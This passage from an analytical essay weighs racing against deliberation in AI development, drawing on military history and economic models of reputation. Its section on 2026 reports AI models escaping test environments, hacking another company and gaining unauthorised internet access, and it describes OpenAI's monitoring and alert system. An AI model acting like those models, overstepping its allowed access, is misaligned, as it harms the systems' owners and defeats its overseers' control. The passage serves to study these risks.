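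John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what it means, decides and acts. Boyd drew partly on the air war in Korea. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb the American F-86, but the F-86 gave its pilot a better view and easier controls, so he could switch manoeuvres sooner. Boyd argued that the side with the faster cycle leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

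Suppose one brigade makes a decision every 10 minutes and its opponent every 15. An AI adviser that adds five minutes to the faster brigade's cycle removes its advantage in speed, while one that saves its staff five minutes of sorting through reports doubles its pace. Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the cycle, because a commander who misreads the situation only makes mistakes sooner by deciding faster. His theory therefore supports good advice as well as speed.

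The American armed forces use the term "decision advantage" for the ability to decide better and faster than an enemy. Those two aims can conflict, and the Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, favoured speed in the AI strategy it issued on 9 January. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war and to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in law.

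Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* objects that Hegseth measures success by how fast the department adopts AI instead of how reliably it works. This is only partly fair, since he also asked for measures of how AI affects missions. But he compared the risk of slow adoption with the risk of mistakes without estimating either, and which is greater must depend on the decision. Both can lead to deaths in combat, but with a tool for office paperwork, slow adoption and most mistakes do little harm.

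The strategy applies to all these uses. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy has adopted the same position on alignment. Daily users of the department's main AI platform grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, and they use it for work ranging from routine office tasks to combat operations. The administration's position has since softened somewhat. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes two June directives that still seek faster adoption but signal more caution about advanced models.

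### The claim that a state cannot pause

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument to AI development as a whole in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. If China pulled ahead, he added, "then nothing else matters".

There is some evidence for the first part, which is a prediction about China. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that China's foreign ministry objected to American AI companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. It cites research suggesting that the story of such a race was largely created by people linked to the United States, many of them in the technology industry. China's objection to a slowdown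 proposed by American companies is also weak evidence about how it would respond to a joint pause that both governments could verify.

The second part of Bessent's claim implies that no danger could justify losing the lead, which would make every objection worthless. His government has not acted as if this were true. Eight days later, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China. In November he said that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing takes time, so American officials evidently accept some delay. But they have not accepted much restraint. President Trump warned at a summit that month that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects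 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### When there are only seconds to decide

Some military decisions must be made too quickly for consultation. The crew of the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, may have only seconds to respond. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly.

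During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But the crews also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, because the system misidentified both planes as missiles.

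Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in Iraq, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If an air-defence system mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise at least four false alarms for every real attack. The Patriots did far better, shooting down only two friendly aircraft. Yet these were two of only 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board noted that operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, but they faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

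No adviser could have studied the radar tracks in the time available. But years earlier, the Army could have settled many of the important questions, including which mode to use, how to train operators and which routes returning aircraft should take. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind after using that mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. In 1992 Hawley urged developers to be cautious about the mode, by his account without success. Exercises had also repeatedly shown that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft worked badly.

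The Army had 11 years to heed Hawley's warning, so a lack of time cannot explain why it did not. During those years, Patriot officers trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles and lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). *Machine Failing* (2024) also blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who developed the software.

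Allowing time for human review is little use if the people who must use it do not understand how it works. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, meaning only to prepare them. The crews' systems were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

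Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). People were also involved in both Patriot shootdowns. Human involvement helps only if people have the time, information and training to disagree with the machine. Before a battle, an AI adviser could simulate thousands of situations to find those in which a firing rule would kill friendly crews.

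### Whether open debate helps states win wars

Governments usually have weeks or months to decide whether to start a war. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies make this decision better. They examined wars between states from 1816 to 1987 and left out draws. The table shows how often each kind of state won. Oligarchies here are governments between democracy and dictatorship.

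| | Started the war | Was attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 93% | 63% |
| Oligarchies | 58% | 40% |
| Dictatorships | 60% | 34% |

Reiter and Stam think democratic leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters may punish them for losing. Open debate also gives leaders better information about their chances, whereas a dictator's officials may be afraid to deliver bad news. They add that soldiers from democracies tend to fight with more initiative, which could help explain why democracies also did well when others attacked them. They reject two other common explanations for democracies' success in war, that democracies put more of their economies into war and that they come to each other's aid.

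Michael Desch replied in 2002 that many of these wars were poor tests of democracy. Some democracies were far stronger than their enemies, and some won alongside undemocratic allies, as Britain and the United States did with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He concluded that military power and other circumstances matter much more than the type of government.

Alexander Downes re-analysed Reiter and Stam's data in 2009, including draws and separating states that joined a war later from those that started it or were its original targets. With these changes, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Reiter and Stam disputed the changes. The 93% figure is based on 14 victories in only 15 wars, so adding three draws would lower it to 78%.

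Downes also questioned the explanation, using President Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. George Ball, a senior State Department official, had warned Johnson that the United States was unlikely to win. Downes argues that Johnson went ahead despite the warning partly because he feared that losing Vietnam would wreck his domestic reforms. The pressure on him came more from American politics than from the enemy. Johnson also played down the escalation in public, which limited the debate that was supposed to protect the country from a bad decision.

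A record of victories can also overstate how well careful states do. A government that heeds a warning and stays out of a war it would have lost improves its record, but its rival may get what it wanted without fighting, much as Brook could win the prize after Arden abandoned the research race. The evidence that open debate helps states win is therefore suggestive at best. Still, neither Desch nor Downes found that democracies did worse than other states, which counts against the idea that debate puts them at a serious disadvantage.

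### Trained advisers in the Prussian army

Prussia is a more direct example of an army that gained from advice. After Napoleon crushed it in 1806, reformers accepted that birth or royal favour would often put mediocre men in command, and decided to give these men expert advisers. The General Staff selected promising officers, taught them at a war academy, and had them study past campaigns and play war games. Each senior commander received a chief of staff from this group. The commander made the final decision, but his chief of staff shared responsibility for it and could report a disagreement to his superiors on the General Staff.

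The Prussian staff did much of its thinking during years of peace, especially about railways, and this made the army faster than its enemies once war began. In 1866 Prussia used five railway lines to bring its armies to the Austrian frontier, while Austria had only one line to the main front. Prussia won the decisive battle within three weeks of the war's start. In 1870 the Prussians and their German allies moved about 460,000 men to the French frontier in 18 days, while many French reservists were still looking for their regiments.

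Other countries followed Prussia's example. France reformed its staff and founded a war college in the 1870s, and Japan hired a Prussian officer, Jakob Meckel, to teach its staff in 1885. The United States and Britain created general staffs in the early 1900s.

The Prussians had advantages besides their general staff. In 1866 their infantry's rifles fired several times as fast as Austria's, and in 1870 they had better artillery and more men than France. But French soldiers had the better rifle in 1870 and still lost, so weapons alone do not explain the result. It is hard to say how much the staff contributed, but other armies had strong reason to judge correctly, and they thought it worth copying.

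By 1914 the same system had left Germany with too few choices. Its planners expected to fight both France and Russia and intended to defeat France first. In 1913 they stopped updating their alternative plan to deploy mainly in the east. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia. Moltke, a nephew of the general who had won in 1866 and 1870, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," the Kaiser said. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, so the plan to attack in the west went ahead.

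Russia's generals also objected when the tsar wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, because this would disrupt their plan to mobilise against Germany as well. In both countries, military advisers opposed the more limited action because they had not prepared for it.

Historians disagree about how much these plans mattered. Marc Trachtenberg argued that leaders in 1914 understood what mobilisation would mean and were not simply carried along by timetables. Hermann von Staabs, the head of the German army's railway section, later insisted that his section could have turned the army east. If he was right, Moltke's advice was wrong as well as inflexible. A state that wants to decide quickly in a crisis therefore needs several well-prepared plans and an adviser who keeps looking for others. An AI adviser could make preparing these plans much less work, though soldiers would still have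 to practise them.

### The race for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. Many of its scientists were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In 1942, however, the German army gave up on building one quickly. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb.

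The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 because his reason for joining was gone, and he was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945. A committee led by the physicist James Franck argued that using the bomb without warning would make an arms race harder to prevent. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition urging restraint, but it never reached President Truman. The Americans tested the first bomb that month and dropped two on Japan in August.

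Other motives had replaced the fear of Germany. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people, and officials wanted to end it quickly. Some were also thinking about the Soviet Union. But no other country was close to building a bomb. Even with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not test its first until August 1949. A few months' delay in 1945 could have prolonged the war, but it would hardly have reduced a lead of four years.

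A leader who hurries because of a rival should keep checking whether the rival is still competing. The people in charge of the Manhattan Project had little reason to check, because continuing protected their budget and offered hope of ending the war. Because of secrecy, most of the project's workers did not know what they were building, so they could not ask whether it was still necessary.

In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe's calculations soon showed that this was extremely unlikely, and work continued. The physicists examined this danger even though they believed they were in a close race, and the check took very little effort.

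### Why AI is different

AI development is still much more open than the bomb project was. Companies sell many of their models to the public, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the United States and China do not yet control AI as secretively as they did nuclear weapons. The same paper predicts that a race would increase secrecy and make it harder to debate the dangers publicly. That would weaken the open criticism that Reiter and Stam credit for democracies' success. A head of state could still consult an AI adviser in secret, but the adviser would have only the evidence that officials gave it, and outsiders could not correct the officials' mistakes.

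The size of a lead is also harder to judge in AI than in missiles, because satellites can count silos but can't measure a model's abilities. Released models are a poor guide because companies may have better ones in reserve. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two states could go to war because each misjudges the balance of power and expects to win.

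Bessent's statements show how vague official estimates are. In April 2026 he put the American lead at three to six months, as Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In May he said that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. In November he thought China was probably many years behind in building its own AI chips. These claims are compatible, since a country can be far behind in chips and close behind in models, but they support very different responses to an adviser who recommends a delay. A 90-day pause would use up all of a three-month lead, half of a six-month lead and very little of a lead measured in years.

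The uncertainty also weakens a popular argument for racing first and being careful later. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States build a healthy lead and then use part of it to make advanced AI safe. The plan works only if leaders know how large the lead is and are willing to give some of it up. Officials who believe that nothing matters more than staying ahead will keep finding reasons to put that off.

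The biggest difference may be the shared harm that the race models assume. When Prussia beat Austria, Austria's mistakes hurt mainly Austria, but a loss of control over advanced AI could ruin the winner too. In the 1940s Bethe could check the worst case using known physics, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

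A hypothetical example shows how the fear of losing affects how much danger a state will accept. Suppose an official values winning the race at 100, losing it at 40 and a disaster at 0. If her country holds back, the chance of disaster is 5%, and if no disaster occurs, the country has a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. Racing raises that chance of winning to 60%, so she should race only if the chance of disaster from racing is below 20%. If she considers losing as bad as a disaster, the limit rises to about 37%. An adviser could therefore persuade her to slow down by showing her that her country could recover from second place, even if her estimate of the danger stayed the same.

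## What happened when AI companies slowed down in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work because they were unsure it was safe, even though each was trying to stay ahead of the other. These decisions resemble Arden's six-week wait more closely than the older cases do. The table lists the events in order.

| Period | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
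| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos models | Safeguards against hacking were not ready |
| July and August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run for longer | A security incident and test results for a new model |
| July and August | Anthropic | Some training and some tests of hacking ability | Unauthorised actions by its models |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model gained unauthorised internet access |
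| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | A higher standard of alignment and security |

### OpenAI after the July incident

In July, OpenAI's models got out of a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Its staff then reviewed the halted work piece by piece to decide what could safely restart.

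On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described two longer interruptions. For two weeks the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to search its research systems for weaknesses and to monitor more of its models' activity. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs gave better evidence that the models would behave as intended. OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because tests had led it to conclude on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework.

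In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Product work, most releases and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February, but most customers could not use them until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Until then, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Commey's model, described earlier, covers this kind of head start for defenders.

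In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused outside tests of hacking ability on unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

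Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge amount of data, from November until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November, and no incident prompted it, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei also described two restrictions on finished models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it continued testing. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic may wait longer if it is not satisfied with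 its progress by January.

Anthropic has reassigned more than 100 technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

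### What slowing down cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. It did estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If OpenAI has a fixed number of chips, the monitored work has to shrink by about a sixth. A two-week pause is only 4% of a year and happens once, so the permanent monitoring may slow OpenAI's research more than the pause did.

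Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic therefore had this ability for at most about eight months before a Chinese rival nearly caught up, and for half of that time it sold the models to very few customers.

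He also calls the six-week delay "very substantial", in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

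In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic may release its next model six weeks late, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so later models should be delayed much less. However, Amodei's main purpose was to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks of work could achieve that even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

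Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have more effect than the longer pretraining delay, because it applies to every new model and directly slows the use of AI to build better AI. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model, and Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment.

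Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of how much money is at stake. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If revenue kept growing at that rate and the delay set all of this growth back by six weeks, Anthropic's revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The real loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can still sell and improve its existing models, but it could be larger if customers left permanently.

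The third quarter also shows how hard it is to trace a company's results to a pause. OpenAI paused part of its training that summer, yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. His reasons include customers' dislike of several Claude models and the quality of Astra, which evidently competed well even though OpenAI had paused some of its training. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days before Anthropic announced its own delay. How much that delay hurts Anthropic will not be clear for months, because pretraining of the postponed model has not begun.

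In the race models, rivals might slow down when they see a competitor do so. The events of 2026 are poor evidence for this, because both companies that paused work in the summer had just had security incidents and so had their own reasons to pause. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own essay. As Lotz describes it, they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These proposals did not themselves delay a model.

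### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had sounded less willing to slow down alone while preparing to go public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but that other measures to slow AI had to cover the whole industry. He also reports that its main business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

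Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz had already argued that the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and the delay supports his view. Companies write prospectuses for people who want profits, and investors can sue if one leaves out a serious risk. So the prospectus is better evidence of the risks Anthropic worries about than of how it will act.

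But the delay was short enough to fit the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He suggests a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. Gan's model gives a reason for this difference: a laboratory that slowed down alone lost far less when the slowdown was small.

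Anthropic can also withstand a delay more easily than most companies. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion in hand when it filed the prospectus, and its stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, a record. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares but cannot outvote them.

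### Whether the delays were self-serving

In June, Anthropic called for the option of an industry-wide slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that this came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026) reports that investors had just valued the company at $965 billion. A slowdown that applied to everyone could have protected its position. That motive might explain the June call but hardly explains the November delay, which held back only Anthropic and which the company announced after selling the shares.

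Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized Anthropic more broadly in October, after the leak of an AI safety bill that the company supported. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists among his charges enormous deals for computing power, a secret team designing chips, the use of Claude for 26% of internal research and development tasks, and quiet changes to safety commitments. Calvin argued that Anthropic's employees would have condemned OpenAI for the same conduct.

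Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business but made AI safer. They included the Mythos delay and biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He also conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better. Calvin's list and Amodei's may both be accurate, because Amodei wants Anthropic to compete at the frontier and set an example there, a strategy he calls the "race to the top".

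Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company racing for the lead makes others race too. RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, arguing that the company should not stop alone if, for example, AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly but only 60% when a rival does.

Extending the example shows when Mowshowitz's objection would defeat this defence. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning the race. By taking part, it raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if its presence also makes every company hurry, and this lowers everyone's chance of success by more than seven percentage points, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race. Nobody knows how large that effect is. The example is also an argument against stopping for good,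 and is much weaker against a six-week delay.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for later stages of training anyway. Others replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be risking people's trust for very little gain. These are reasons to believe Amodei, but they do not show that the delay changed Anthropic's plans. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to check whether it did.

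OpenAI's summer pause is less open to this suspicion because everyone knew what had gone wrong. But for the same reason, it is weaker evidence that a company will give up part of its lead before any harm is done.

### Where the warnings came from

Neither company has said that an AI adviser prompted any of these decisions. The warnings came from incidents, tests and employees. After the incidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours (Fortune, 2026). Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses, though the incidents alone could explain them. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed the pauses but wanted companies to act proactively next time.

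Employees remained worried. In August a person familiar with the laboratories described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The July incidents support this, because they happened during testing, before customers were involved. Delaying a release can prevent misuse by customers, but it does not stop a model from causing harm inside the company or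 escaping.

Leaders may also find employees harder to ignore than an AI adviser. Employees can resign, sign letters and talk to reporters, and a company that loses its best researchers loses ground to competitors. A chief executive who overrules an AI adviser in private risks none of this. Leaders may therefore heed the same objection from an AI system less readily than the events of 2026 suggest.

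OpenAI's new monitoring comes closer to an AI system whose objections people have to answer. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble and send what they flag to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

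OpenAI's rule requires far less evidence than Arden needed to delay its payroll agent. This can make sense because stopping one piece of work for a few hours costs little. If the interruption costs $50,000 and a breach would cost $100 million, a one in 2,000 chance of a breach is enough to justify stopping. If the same rule applied to a whole model, one unexplained alarm might stop a company for months.

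## Whether a reputation for safety wins customers

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up research time, and possibly sales, when they slowed down. They could recover some of the loss if customers preferred to buy from companies they considered careful. A safety reputation is what customers, recruits and governments believe about how carefully a company works. If it brings in enough business, it reduces the deliberation penalty, and a company that heeds an AI adviser's objection could recover part of what it loses by doing so.

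### How reputation can pay for caution

Economists have studied this problem for goods whose quality buyers cannot check before they pay. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which customers tell one another everything, so a company that cheats one of them loses them all. No court enforces promises, and managers do not value honesty for its own sake. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of careful work, every company still cheats, because an honest company earns nothing above its costs and so has nothing to lose when customers leave. Companies keep their promises only if they earn a premium and the future premiums are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler credit a similar idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths, doctors and lawyers earn more because people have to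 trust them.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium must be. By the equations in his earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the price has to be at least

careful cost + ((1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) × cost saved by cheating,

where *r* is the interest rate per period and *n* is the number of periods before customers discover the cheating.

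Suppose it costs Arden $10 a year to serve a customer carefully and $6 to do it carelessly, and the interest rate is 10%. If customers discover carelessness after one year and leave, the price must be at least $10.40 for carelessness to be no more profitable than care. At that price, a careful company earns 40 cents per customer every year, which is worth $4.40 today, the same amount a careless company earns in its only year. If discovery takes three years, the careless company earns its higher profit for three years, and the price must be at least $11.32.

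Some carelessness may never be detected. Shapiro says customers may find a product's safety features hard to judge even after buying it. If carelessness has a fixed chance of being detected each year, the premium is the interest rate divided by that chance, times the cost saved.

| When customers discover carelessness | Lowest price that keeps Arden careful |
|---|---|
| After one year | $10.40 |
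| After three years | $11.32 |
| After ten years | $16.37 |
| With a 10% chance each year | $14.00 |
| With a 1% chance each year | $50.00 |

If only a once-in-a-century accident would expose Arden's carelessness, customers would have to pay five times the cost of careful service for reputation alone to keep Arden careful, and few would pay that much. Reputation therefore does little to prevent rare disasters. If a disaster ruined everyone, no customers would be left to punish the company responsible. Arden might still be careful because it feared lawsuits or bankruptcy, which the model leaves out.

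A good reputation also takes a long time to become profitable. In Shapiro's model, customers have no reason to trust a newcomer, so they pay it only $6. If the newcomer is careful, it loses $4 per customer in the first year and then earns 40 cents a year. It needs ten years to recover the loss, even ignoring interest. A startup that expects to run out of money in two years cannot count on this income, whereas a company with patient investors can.

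In both models, careful work also never goes wrong. Real customers have to tell carelessness from bad luck, which is hard after a single accident.

### Restaurants, airlines and chemical companies

Reputation works better when customers can see which sellers are careful. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores then rose and customers began to choose restaurants partly by hygiene.

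Airline passengers have much less evidence for judging safety, because crashes are rare. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a serious accident lowered the value of an airline's shares, but by much less than the accident cost society. Passengers hardly reacted to accidents before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and the evidence that they reacted afterwards was weak.

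The chemical industry's problem was that people could not tell its companies apart. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As King and Lenox recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Klein and Leffler had noted that when people confuse companies in this way, a company that sells poor quality loses only part of the business its conduct costs the industry, so it has too little reason to be careful.

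The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all of its roughly 180 members had to join. The programme included more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. The association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By contrast, the American nuclear industry's association has twice shared its assessment of a member with the government regulator, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

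King and Lenox argue that a programme without penalties can act as a "smoke screen". Because all its members look alike, careless companies can share its reputation without doing the work. After an accident, they can cite their membership as evidence that they were careful. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

A later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, supports them. It examined 2,735 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies that join a programme may differ from those that do not, so the study used facts about a company's other plants to isolate the effect of joining. For example, political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join Responsible Care but would not directly change pollution at the owner's plant in Louisiana.

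On average, plants owned by Responsible Care members cut pollution per employee no more than similar plants outside the programme. By some estimates, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's usual improvement. The number of employees is only a rough guide to how much a plant produces, so these increases are less certain than the absence of a clear benefit. Yet the programme seems to have reduced the harm that one member's accident did to the rest of the industry. If so, members gained some of the protection of a good reputation without polluting less.

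Catastrophic AI risk is more like pollution from a plant, which mostly harms the neighbours, than like a dirty restaurant, which harms its customers. AI companies' safety policies also resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, because each company writes its own policy and largely decides whether it has complied. But people can tell Claude from ChatGPT more easily than they can tell one chemical company from another, and the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic can check more than the chemical association did.

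### What business customers pay for

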